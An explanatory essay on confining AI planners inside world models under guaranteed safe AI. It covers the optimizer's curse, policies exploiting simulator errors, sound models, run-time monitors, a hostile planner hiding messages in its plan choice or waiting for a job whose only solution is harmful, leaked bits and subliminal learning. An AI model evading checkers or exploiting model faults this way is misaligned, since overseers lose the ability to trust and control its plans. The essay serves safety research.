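His view is plausible for new laws of physics but less convincing for cooling plants. The stiff seal is a known physical effect that the engineers left out of one equation, and such omissions are the most likely to leave traces elsewhere in the model. These traces may also be more common in an ambitious model than in a narrow one. The world model that Kolly and Segerie described would start at quantum chemistry and work upward, so a planner could look for places where the chemistry was inconsistent with the simpler description of the valve. A model that contained only flow rates and valve positions would give the planner much less evidence.

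Confinement works best for facts that arose by chance at a particular plant. If a valve sticks because a worker dropped it in 2019, the planner cannot discover this by reasoning about rubber and motors, as long as nothing in the model depends on the fall.

Even where the traces exist, following them can take too much computing. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues had a language model predict the output of a cellular automaton with part of the starting row hidden. The computing needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the language model had to try every combination. In a second task, they hid some of the probabilities used to generate a sequence of symbols. The language model learned to estimate the missing values from the sequence itself, although the program that produced the data did no such estimation. Recovering hidden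 facts can therefore take little computing or a prohibitive amount, and it may be hard to tell which in advance.

Nora Ammann, defending guaranteed safe AI against its critics, restricts it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The case for confinement needs at least this limit on the planner's abilities. The stiff seal example shows that it needs more, since a planner could exploit the valve using physics that any engineer knows. The planner must also be unable to infer, from the rest of the model, any omitted fact that matters to the safety specification.

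Engineers could test for this as Yudkowsky's scientists tested their students, by removing known faults from the world model, training a planner in what remains, and checking whether it can predict those faults. They could also use a method from Hewitt and colleagues that doesn't rely on the planner's answers. They would train one simple predictor on the model alone and another on the model together with the planner's internal state, then compare their accuracy. If the second is more accurate, the planner has worked out something that the simple predictor could not get from the model. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because the faults that matter are the ones nobody knows about, and a more capable planner might work out what this one could not.

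## How an uninformed planner still exploits errors in the model

An uninformed planner still exploits errors because training rewards whatever scores well in the world model. The search therefore moves toward plans that an error makes look better than they are, while an error that makes a plan look worse does no harm because the planner passes over that plan. A confined planner cannot distinguish a deserved high score from an undeserved one, because everything it has learned came from the model that contains the error.

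### The optimizer's curse

The simplest version of the problem doesn't involve AI. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated.

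Write the estimate of option i as its true value plus an error:

Vᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ

Suppose three options are all worth zero, and their estimated values have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is the expected disappointment because the option is worth zero. With 30 options the expected disappointment is about 2, according to the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With 1,000 it is about 3.2. So if a world model scores 1,000 equally good cooling plans with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the highest score is about 3.2σ too high on average. Searching more plans increases this error slowly, to about 4.9σ for a million plans.

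Real differences between the options weaken the effect. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected disappointment for three options as 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. Plans can also share errors. If the model is wrong about a valve, its estimates for all the plans that use that valve are affected. 1,000 plans may therefore contain far fewer than 1,000 independent errors, but a single mistake can then lift a whole group of plans to the top of the ranking.

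Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayes' rule before choosing. If true values vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the adjusted estimate is

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Shrinking high scores toward the mean makes the forecast more accurate, but if every plan has the same σ, the ranking doesn't change and the planner proposes the same plan. The choice changes only if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the blog post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine may be off by as much as 19 either way, and the highest reads 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins.

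*Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a university lecture, raises an objection about where the probabilities come from. The engineers at the cooling plant would have to know that the model's scores for cold, high-pressure plans are less reliable than the rest. If they knew that, they would already suspect the valve.

### Five bad plans among the best twenty

The checker at the plant accepts 1,000 plans, of which ten would burst a pipe. Suppose plans are scored by the energy they save, and running the network cold and at high pressure saves a lot of energy in the model. The bad plans then tend to score highly. Say that 5 of the 20 best-scoring plans rely on the valve opening in conditions where the real valve sticks. A confined planner has no information that a burst is possible, but if it picks one of these 20 plans at random, it will burst a pipe 25 percent of the time, compared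 with 1 percent if it picks at random from all 1,000.

This does not violate the limit on a confined planner, which depends on how an ideal reasoner would rate the riskiest accepted plan. A reasoner familiar with engineers' mistakes would be suspicious of an unusually high score under unusual conditions, and would rate the risk of the top 20 plans well above 1 percent. If it rated the risk at 25 percent, two leaked bits would be enough to raise the limit to 100 percent, compared with seven bits at a 1 percent rating.

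An informed hostile planner still causes a burst every time, while an informed protective one picks one of the 15 sound plans in the top 20, with little or no extra energy use. The protective planner could also warn the engineers about the valve. The warning would be useful even if nobody trusted the planner, because an engineer could check it by cooling the valve, raising the pressure and seeing whether it opens. Confinement removes the danger, but it also prevents such warnings.

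Suppose an informed planner is hostile with probability p and protective otherwise. It then bursts a pipe with probability p, while a confined planner does so with probability 25 percent, so confinement lowers the risk only if p is above 25 percent. If the confined planner's choice were unrelated to the fault, the threshold would be 1 percent. These figures treat every burst as equally bad, which favors the informed planner, because a hostile one would choose the worst burst it could find at the worst moment. Even so, uninformed exploitation considerably weakens the case for confinement, and anything that reduces the 25 percent strengthens that case.

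Other informed AI systems could supply some of the missing warnings. In Dalrymple's 2022 design, the modellers read the maintenance reports. But they write the world model before any plan exists, so they may see no reason to mention one valve among hundreds until a plan depends on it.

### Policies trained inside learned models

The numbers in the valve example are invented. Experiments give some idea of how often planners actually exploit errors in the model, though nearly all of them use neural networks trained on recordings as the world model. Such models rank near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, and a model that experts had audited should contain fewer errors.

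Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what would happen next, then trained a small controller, with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the network's predictions. Because the controller was trained without the real game, it was close to a confined planner in the strict sense. In early runs it learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from firing at all, or that put out fireballs as they formed, though neither trick works in Doom.

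A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
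| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with almost perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survives for 210 steps. The best controller in the real game had the second-lowest score in the model.

A theoretical result from 2026 suggests that better models will reduce this problem but not end it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. If the planner can adjust its action probabilities smoothly, such a pair exists unless the model ranks all policies correctly or scores them all the same. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies does not help. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and it shows only that such a pair exists, not that training will find it.

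The same paper works out how far ahead a planner can look before the disagreement becomes serious. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap between the model's probabilities and the real ones for what happens next (the total variation distance). No pair of policies can be in the wrong order by more than ε on both sides as long as the planner's effective horizon, in steps, is at most

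H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 and an error δ of 1 percent, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent, raises H to 101 steps, so the planner can look only about nine times as far ahead.

Many more cases have since appeared in robotics. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch inside learned video models, without demonstrations. In one task, a humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The first policies exploited errors in the video model. In the model's video, one policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another case, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved toward it as if pulled by an invisible force. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, recorded the results,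 and retrained the video model on the recordings. After seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5, the final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real attempts.

In that work, a standard training algorithm, PPO, learned in the same world model with the same rewards and succeeded 1 time in 10. In another comparison, replacing the large video model with a smaller, less accurate one produced no successes. The outcome depends on both how the planner searches and the model it searches in.

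In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published neural simulator of a four-legged robot and trained walking policies in several versions of it. He then tested the policies in a separate physics simulation that stood in for the robot. Policies from three rebuilt versions scored higher in training than a policy from the published version (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07), but all three fell in every test episode. The policy from the published version fell in 10 percent of episodes.

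The cause was that the rebuilt simulators learned from a recording of 10,000 moments of walking that included no falls. With no examples of falling to learn from, they predicted falls in at most 0.2 percent of imagined episodes. A cooling plant's records have the same weakness, because operators try to keep pipes from bursting.

Improving the simulator's accuracy did not fix this. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the published simulator, all of which predicted the test physics more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Thirteen of them still produced policies that failed. Ordinary accuracy tests follow recorded actions, so they miss the unrecorded conditions that a planner reaches during training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about robot training in general, saying that a fixed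 simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

Robot world models err more often toward optimism than pessimism, whereas Smith and Winkler assumed that both kinds of error are equally likely. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered action sequences that succeed and ran the altered versions to find which failed. On one set of 484 confirmed failures, a leading model predicted success for about 80 percent. Their explanation is that models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, with one action recorded per situation, and can fit such data without learning what a different action would have done. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that uncorrected world models overestimate success most for the weakest policies, which narrows the apparent gap between good and bad policies.

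Sometimes the model matches an action with the wrong result. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a video model that moved the robot's arm as commanded but could then show the object ending up where a different action would have put it. The model's scores for candidate actions had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the outcomes in a physics simulator, so choosing by those scores was hardly better than guessing. Training the model on the differences between actions taken from the same starting point raised the correlation to 0.36. On a real robot, policies trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0 percent of trials, compared with 76.5 percent for policies trained in the corrected model.

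Training in an imperfect model can still improve a robot policy. Clark, in *Import AI 433*, reports that a policy followed instructions 44.7 percent better on average after further training on data from a world model called Ctrl-World. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, started with an imitation-trained policy that succeeded in 51.1 percent of trials on a real robot arm. Plain training in a learned model raised the success rate to 64.5 percent. Their own method, which starts many imagined runs close to the difficult moments and updates the model with recordings of the improved policy, reached 80.0 percent. On a second, less precise arm, the three success rates were 15.5, 18.9 and 28.9 percent.

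These policies had first learned from real demonstrations, so they were not confined. A failed grasp also does little harm in a robotics laboratory. An average gain of this size would not reassure a plant operator if the remaining failures included a burst pipe.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

One response is to discourage the planner from going where the model is unreliable. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made this idea standard for policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, in proportion to the estimated uncertainty of the prediction:

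adjusted reward = reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how cautious the planner should be. MOReL draws a sharper line. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes it, any step with high uncertainty leads to a state from which the planner cannot return, and this pessimistic model comes with a guarantee on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree. They tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree elsewhere. Singh tested an estimate of this kind from the developers of the legged-robot simulator. It ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the disagreement and the true error at 100 steps ahead. But it greatly understated their size. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared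 with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate.

That makes λ hard to set. The developers had used this penalty to train policies that worked on real robots, but in Singh's rebuilt version, one penalized policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In a simulator trained on much more data, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each imagined episode immediately. Singh attributes part of that failure to mistakes in how he trained the simulator.

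*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) identifies a deeper problem with these penalties, which is that they "trust the model to know where it is wrong". Disagreement between models reveals gaps in the data, but not mistakes that all the models share. Suppose five teams of engineers each write a model of the cooling plant from the same valve catalogue. All five models have the valve opening at any pressure up to 10 bar, so the penalty is zero even if the catalogue is wrong.

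A penalty for departing from the plant's operating history would work better here. If the plant had often run in the bad combination of cold and pressure, the valve would have stuck and somebody would probably have noticed. Undiscovered faults are therefore more likely in conditions where the plant has seldom run, and engineers can measure how far a plan departs from past operation without knowing about any particular fault.

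But a record of the conditions the plant has run in also helps a hostile planner, even a confined one, because it shows where faults are most likely to remain. In the same way, a record of 98 tested combinations out of 100 narrows the fault down to the other two. A penalty in the training reward only influences a planner that is trying to score well. To stop a hostile planner, the checker would have to reject plans that enter poorly tested conditions.

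### What helps without telling the planner more

Adding randomness to the model is the remedy with the clearest evidence. In the Doom experiment, it raised the real score from 193 to 1,092 without giving the controller any new facts about the game. But the choice of temperature, which sets the amount of randomness, did depend on the real game. Testing five settings there and keeping the best can pass on up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which could multiply the limit on harm by five under the doubling rule. Engineers could avoid this leak by fixing the temperature in advance, but they might choose a poor setting.

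Designers can also hide the model's internal workings from the planner. Ha and Schmidhuber let their controller read the hidden state of their world model, which they compare to seeing a game engine's memory, and they thought this made exploits easier to find. A planner for a cooling plant needs only the readings that real sensors would give it.

Another option is to accept a plan that is good enough instead of insisting on the best one, an approach the info-gap lecture recommends and calls "satisficing". AI safety researchers have a version called quantilization, in which the system draws at random from the best fraction q of the options. If ten of 1,000 plans are bad, the chance of drawing a bad one is at most 1 percent divided by q. Even if all ten are among the best 200, a draw from those 200 has a 5 percent chance of picking a bad plan, compared with up to 50 percent for a draw from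 the best 20. The drawn plan saves less energy on average, and the method is of little use for tasks where only the very best plans are useful.

Scoring the winning plan a second time, with independent errors, removes the optimizer's curse from the estimate, because the lucky error that put the plan on top does not carry over. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) applies this to robot training. When an imagined run ends in success, the system generates it again with different random noise and discards the run if the second version fails. This catches successes that depended on the noise, but it would not catch the sticking valve, which opens in the model every time. The checker would miss it too, because it uses the same world model. A second model would have to come from different people using different evidence, and even then both teams might share an error by relying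 on the same catalogue.

Most of the largest measured gains came from correcting the world model with new data, as Amigo and colleagues did in their seven rounds. The planner learns more from this, but the checker gets the same information, so the planner gains no advantage and the confinement holds. However, the researchers found the errors by running the exploiting policy on the real robot. At a cooling plant, that would mean bursting a pipe, unless the engineers could first try the plan on a test rig with the same kind of valve.

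Correcting a model's errors can also make it too pessimistic. Xu and colleagues retrained their model on confirmed failures, and the share of failures it misclassified as successes fell from about 80 percent to between 30 and 43 percent. But in one of the retrained models, the share of real successes misclassified as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent. On another group of tasks, the model predicted failure for almost everything, so it looked cautious but could hardly tell successes from failures. A planner trained in such a model would learn to do nothing, or would choose among the few plans that the model still arbitrarily approved.

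*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) relies on the checker instead. Its example is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a high-scoring shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use the route and the model has never recorded them. The planner needs no information about forklifts if the checker marks the shortcut as uncertified. Delgrange would accept a policy change only if it is an improvement under every model that fits the data. This rule is a step toward world models broad enough to include whatever might really happen.

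## Checkers meant to hold against any planner

If the world model included everything that might happen, any plan that passed the check would be safe, whatever the planner knew. Engineers could then use a planner trained on the whole internet. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, argues for this kind of protection in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*. He says guardrails only try to prevent harm, and against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough". He wants the laws of physics to rule the harm out, however smart the AI system is.

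### Sound models and credal sets

A *sound model* is a world model whose range of allowed outcomes always includes what really happens, though the range may be wide. In a 2025 reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI, Nora Ammann, another co-author, gave the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This is less informative than an exact forecast, but it is true whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45, and it is enough to prove that a part rated for 50 will not overheat.

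Dalrymple and colleagues state the requirement precisely for models that simplify a more detailed description, such as physics. If the detailed laws run for one step from any state of the plant and the result is then simplified, the simplified model must allow that result when it starts from the simplified version of the same state. The model can be vague about the future, but it can't exclude any future that the detailed laws permit. Safety also depends on facts about the starting state that physical laws alone don't determine, such as whether a worker dropped a particular valve in 2019. Engineers have to measure these facts or leave them open.

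A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions used together when no single one can be trusted. If engineers know only that a pump fails on 0 to 2 percent of nights, the model keeps every distribution in that range, and the checker uses the worst one. Davidad describes credal sets as a cautious extension of probability theory that represents uncertainty by ranges, and says mathematicians have rediscovered the idea many times.

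The argument for ignoring the planner is short. Let M be the set of models that the checker considers, and let m* be the one that describes reality. Suppose that

m* is in M, and P(harm | π, m) ≤ ε for every m in M.

Then P(harm | π, m*) ≤ ε, by the second condition applied to m*. Neither condition involves who chose the plan π or what they knew.

Suppose the cooling plant's engineers distrust the valve in the 40 coldest, highest-pressure combinations, where the plant has seldom run. They change the model so that the valve may either open or stick there. Ten plans use each combination, so the checker now rejects 400 of the 1,000 plans and accepts 600. The real fault is in one of the 40 combinations, so none of the accepted plans is harmful. Even a planner that has read the old maintenance report and is trying to burst a pipe can't find an accepted plan that would do it. But the checker also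 rejects about 390 good plans, probably including many of the best, since running cold and at high pressure saved the most energy.

### Unknown facts and chance events

The checker can accept a dangerous plan if the probabilities in M reflect the engineers' uncertainty about an existing fault. Suppose the engineers know that the valve sticks in one of the 100 combinations but not which one, and they write a single model that makes each equally likely. Under that model, every plan has a 1 percent chance of bursting a pipe, so a checker with ε set at 1 percent accepts all 1,000 plans. A hostile planner that knows which combination sticks can still burst a pipe every time, because the fault was there before it chose a plan. The valve in the real plant sticks in one particular combination, say 37, and a model that averages over 100 possible plants does not describe that plant.

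The engineers should instead give M 100 separate members, one for each place the fault could be. Every plan then certainly bursts a pipe under at least one member, so the checker rejects them all. This is harsh but correct, because the planner may know where the fault is. A probability is safe to use only for events that are still undecided when the planner chooses and that it cannot predict, such as a lightning strike later in the week. If a fact is already settled but the engineers don't know it, M needs a separate member for each possibility.

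Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. An accurate model of a human being would be a general AI system, so the world model instead lists things each person might do, and the plan has to be safe whichever of these things they do. For example, a night operator at the plant might open any valve that the control panel allows.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Ammann would also use a run-time monitor to check the model's predictions against sensor readings. Her example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but its error has no certified limit. A monitor could detect when sensor data departs from the approximation and switch to a backup controller.

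In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, the checker determines whether the backup could still bring the system to safety from the states the plan is about to reach. It does this instead of trying to prove the whole plan safe because the backup must take over early enough to rescue the system. If the planner's next two steps would take the system to a state from which the backup could not recover it, the backup takes over before the second step.

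The backup at the cooling plant might slow the pumps and open a relief line, bringing the pressure down in 30 seconds. The checker would then accept any state in which the pipes can hold for 30 seconds. This protection would fail if a pipe burst sooner. It would also fail if the relief line had the same faulty type of valve, because the claim that the backup can recover also depends on the world model.

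Shorter plans are easier to prove safe. If a pump fails on up to 2 percent of nights, a plan that depends on it for one night carries a risk of at most 2 percent, but over ten nights the risk could reach 18 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the checker approves it again. Ten one-night approvals carry the same total risk as one ten-night plan if nobody learns anything in between, so the benefit comes from inspecting the pump each morning before the next approval.

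Monitors may also be harder to build than this suggests. *Certified Control*, a paper from MIT, sets out three properties that a run-time monitor needs and argues that the classic design cannot have all three in a self-driving car. The researchers tested a replacement on obstacle detection and lane following, using simulation and a physical racecar.

### Limiting the planner's choice

Another of Ammann's measures limits the planner's choice of plans. A planner with many acceptable plans could hide a message in which one it chooses, a practice called steganography. If someone can prove that only one plan meets the requirements, the planner can only submit it or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

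Ammann offers uniqueness as a defence against hidden messages, but it also limits informed exploitation. Suppose the plant's requirements specify the accepted plan with the lowest predicted energy use, with ties going to the first in a fixed order. Only one plan qualifies, so a planner that knows about the valve cannot swap in a harmful plan. But the qualifying plan is also the one with the best score, where the optimizer's curse is worst, so uniqueness does not reduce uninformed exploitation. A hostile planner could also decline every job until one came up whose only solution was harmful.

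Most real tasks have many acceptable solutions. In an online exchange, Dalrymple proposed removing differences that don't affect behavior and limiting the information the planner's remaining choices can convey to perhaps two bits a day. Certified random numbers would determine the rest of the choice. With two bits, a planner could narrow the original 1,000 plans to 250, and a random draw would pick among those. Even if the planner kept all ten bad plans, the draw would pick one only 4 percent of the time. The doubling rule for leaked bits applies here to what leaves the planner instead of what enters it, and it works however much the planner knows.

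The cap is harder to enforce on longer outputs. Another participant in the exchange guessed that a practical scheme would let through about one bit per sentence, so a 1,000-sentence answer could carry about 1,000 bits.

### Can a sound model be useful?

A model in which anything might happen is sound but useless, because a checker that used it would reject every plan. In a reply collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple called paralysis, where the AI system does nothing, the most likely way for his approach to fail. He thought people could still specify some ambitious jobs without causing paralysis, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals. Paralysis is safe at first, but operators whose checker rejects every plan will soon want a narrower model.

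Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper, calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be broad enough to be true and narrow enough to prove anything worthwhile. He also objects that advocates use closed domains that people understand well to argue that the approach is feasible, but use current and near-future AI, much of which works in natural language and deals with people, to argue that it is important. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it.

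Ammann concedes much of this. She recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, chaotic systems, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She argues that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI built elsewhere could do. Her answer about feasibility is reasonable, but it means giving up on one guarantee for powerful AI in general. Hatfield-Dodds wanted a demonstration project instead of more papers. ARIA later chose cybersecurity as its first application, which is consistent with his view because software follows rules that people wrote down.

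He thinks run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but sees no point in it for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee. A monitor can still be useful alongside a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being sound and the monitor tests for signs that it isn't. But anyone who wants a monitor has some doubt about the model's soundness, so what the planner knows matters again.

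One proposal for self-driving cars lets an unproven AI system drive while simple, proven code restricts what it may do. A critic expected the restrictions either to stop the car from driving well or to permit actions that nobody could prove safe. A defender answered that most of the rules, on safe distances and right of way, amount to limits on the car's speed, which are easy to check. Even if that is true, the rules guarantee only that the car will not be at fault in a crash, not that nobody will get hurt.

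Andrew Dickson's critique concerns physical systems in general. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to rule out design errors in software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The result did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer running the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect proofs about software would leave about four fifths of the risk in place. Dickson knows of no engineered physical system with the kind of proof advocates hope for. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

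Biology is his hardest case. He argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone, scientists would have to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Ammann replies that showing that a virus cannot infect people would take much less. It would be enough to model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane, and to reject any virus that might get in. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

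This meets the demand for precision. But Dickson also points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to put harmful DNA straight into a cell, and a test of how viruses enter cells would miss that. Credal sets do not solve this problem because, as Kolly and Segerie explain, they help with known uncertainties that are hard to quantify, but not with possibilities that nobody has considered. Checking that the set is broad enough may also be difficult. Kolly and Segerie report a claim that only three people fully understood the version of the theory that Dalrymple planned to use.

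Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, would have the proof cover less. A biosafety board would list permitted DNA sequences, and the checker would ensure that a synthesis machine made only those. The proof would then have to cover only the machine, which engineers can design to be easy to model, and the board would judge the biology.

A comment on davidad's 2022 draft argues that the search for a policy could itself undermine the checker's proof. The commenter was probably Nate Soares, whom *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) lists as the plan's critic. In the comment's example, an AI system has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The checker must prove that the system's policy will very probably do this, and have no other large effect, under every model in a convex set. The hope is that for any trick the system might try, at least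 one model in the set would reveal it, and the proof would fail. But the commenter objects that "something that can find that policy is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". A search powerful enough to solve the strawberry problem may also find a trick that no model in the set reveals.

The commenter thought that if the idea worked, someone should be able to demonstrate it in a toy example, with a set of models broad enough to exclude the tricks but narrow enough to allow some useful policy. The commenter said Dalrymple agreed that this should be possible and had it on his list.

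Confinement relieves part of this pressure, because a confined planner cannot deliberately aim for such a gap.

### When confinement still helps

Suppose the engineers have widened the model to cover the 40 doubtful combinations, but can't be sure the fault is among them. If it lies among the other 60, the model is unsound and ten of the 600 accepted plans are harmful. An informed hostile planner will pick one of the ten, but a confined planner, even a hostile one, can only guess. If the 60 combinations are equally likely to contain the fault, it has a 1 in 60 chance of hitting it.

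| Chance that the model is unsound | Risk from an informed hostile planner | Risk from a confined planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 6% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.7% |

If the plant can tolerate a risk of 0.1 percent, confinement changes the decision when the chance of an unsound model is between 0.1 and 6 percent. Below that range, the engineers could use even an informed hostile planner. Above it, they should not run the plant with either planner, confined or informed. Confinement reduces the risk most in the bottom row, but the remaining 1.7 percent is still too high. Confinement is therefore most valuable when the model is probably sound but the engineers can't be certain that it is.

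The range is narrower if the search favors plans that trigger the fault. At the 25 percent rate in the earlier example, a confined planner would stay within the limit only if the chance of an unsound model were 0.4 percent or less. Widening the model helps here too, because it removes the cold, high-pressure plans that the search favored in that example. As before, confinement lowers the risk only if an informed planner would be hostile more than 1 time in 60, given the table's figures.

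All the figures for the confined planner apply only if nothing has leaked. When the model has a 5 percent chance of being unsound, one leaked bit could double the risk from 0.08 to about 0.17 percent, which is over the plant's limit.

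## How outside knowledge reaches a planner trained from scratch

Suppose the cooling plant's engineers skip pretraining, so their planner starts with random parameters and practises only in the world model. Facts about the real plant can still reach the planner through the engineers' choices, material a language model writes, hints during the search, and the plant's sensors once the planner is running. Facts that come through the world model do not count as leakage, because the checker has them too.

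### Choosing by real results

Engineers usually choose the size of the planner's network, its training time and the exact reward by seeing what works, because the world model does not determine them. Suppose they train 128 planners with different settings, run a plan from each at the real plant for an hour, and keep the planner whose plan used the least energy. As with the five temperature settings in the Doom experiment, choosing the winner can pass on information about the real world, in this case up to log₂ 128 = 7 bits. If each plan starts with a 1 percent risk of harm, 7 bits are enough to remove the limit on harm.

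Most contests would reveal little about one valve. But if the stuck valve cuts energy use sharply for a few hours before the pipe bursts, the hour-long test favors the plans that hit the fault. If each of the 128 plans uses one of the 100 combinations of temperature and pressure at random, the chance that at least one uses the bad combination is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72 percent, and such a plan wins. Selection has then raised the risk from 1 percent to 72 percent, although no planner is hostile and none has any information about the valve. A test that ran until the pipe burst would weed out the bad plans instead.

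The leak grows if the designers learn more than which planner won. A full ranking of 128 planners can carry about 716 bits, and an engineer who studies the sensor logs before adjusting the reward could pass on more.

Designers' experience also enters in ways that are harder to count. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a walking controller entirely on simulated robots that a program generated, without the exact measurements of any robot on the market. But the program followed common design principles of existing legged robots, and the reward included penalties meant to prevent hardware damage. At the cooling plant, such knowledge is harmless if the engineers also write it into the world model. It becomes a leak if somebody adds a penalty for cold running to the reward after a near miss one winter without telling the people who maintain the model.

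This is the easiest leak to close. The engineers can fix the training program before anyone takes measurements at the plant, and choose among planners only by their scores in the world model. When they learn something from the real plant, they can correct the world model and train a new planner with the same program. If they must hold a contest, they can at least keep the number of entrants small.

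### Material written by a language model

The planner needs many scenarios of weather, demand and pump failures to practice in the world model, and a pretrained language model could easily write them. If its training data included the old maintenance report, the language model may write scenarios in which operators always warm the network before raising the pressure, and the planner could learn that pattern. A careful reader might notice the pattern, but text can also pass on other traits that no reader would detect.

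Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune an existing model, the student, by training it further on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favorite animal, it often names the owl.

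*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original work, the preference passed between models derived from the same starting model but not between different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher on average, whatever the outputs are about. The theorem does not apply to a planner that starts from its own random parameters, because it shares no starting point with a language model.

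A student network can learn more from its teacher when both start from the same parameters. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested this with small networks. They trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits and gave it three spare outputs that its training never used. The student learned to copy only the spare outputs, on images of pure noise, yet it recognized 54 percent of real digits, where guessing would get 10 percent. They then trained the teacher in larger steps, which moved its parameters far from the shared start. The teacher still recognized 95 percent of digits, but its student recognized only 10 percent. The spare outputs carried about 1.8 bits of information about the digit in both cases, but the second student could not use it. A separate starting point therefore makes the information hard to use but does not remove it,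 and a more capable student might be able to use it.

Follow-up work has also found transfer between models that don't share starting parameters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small language models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model.

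| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

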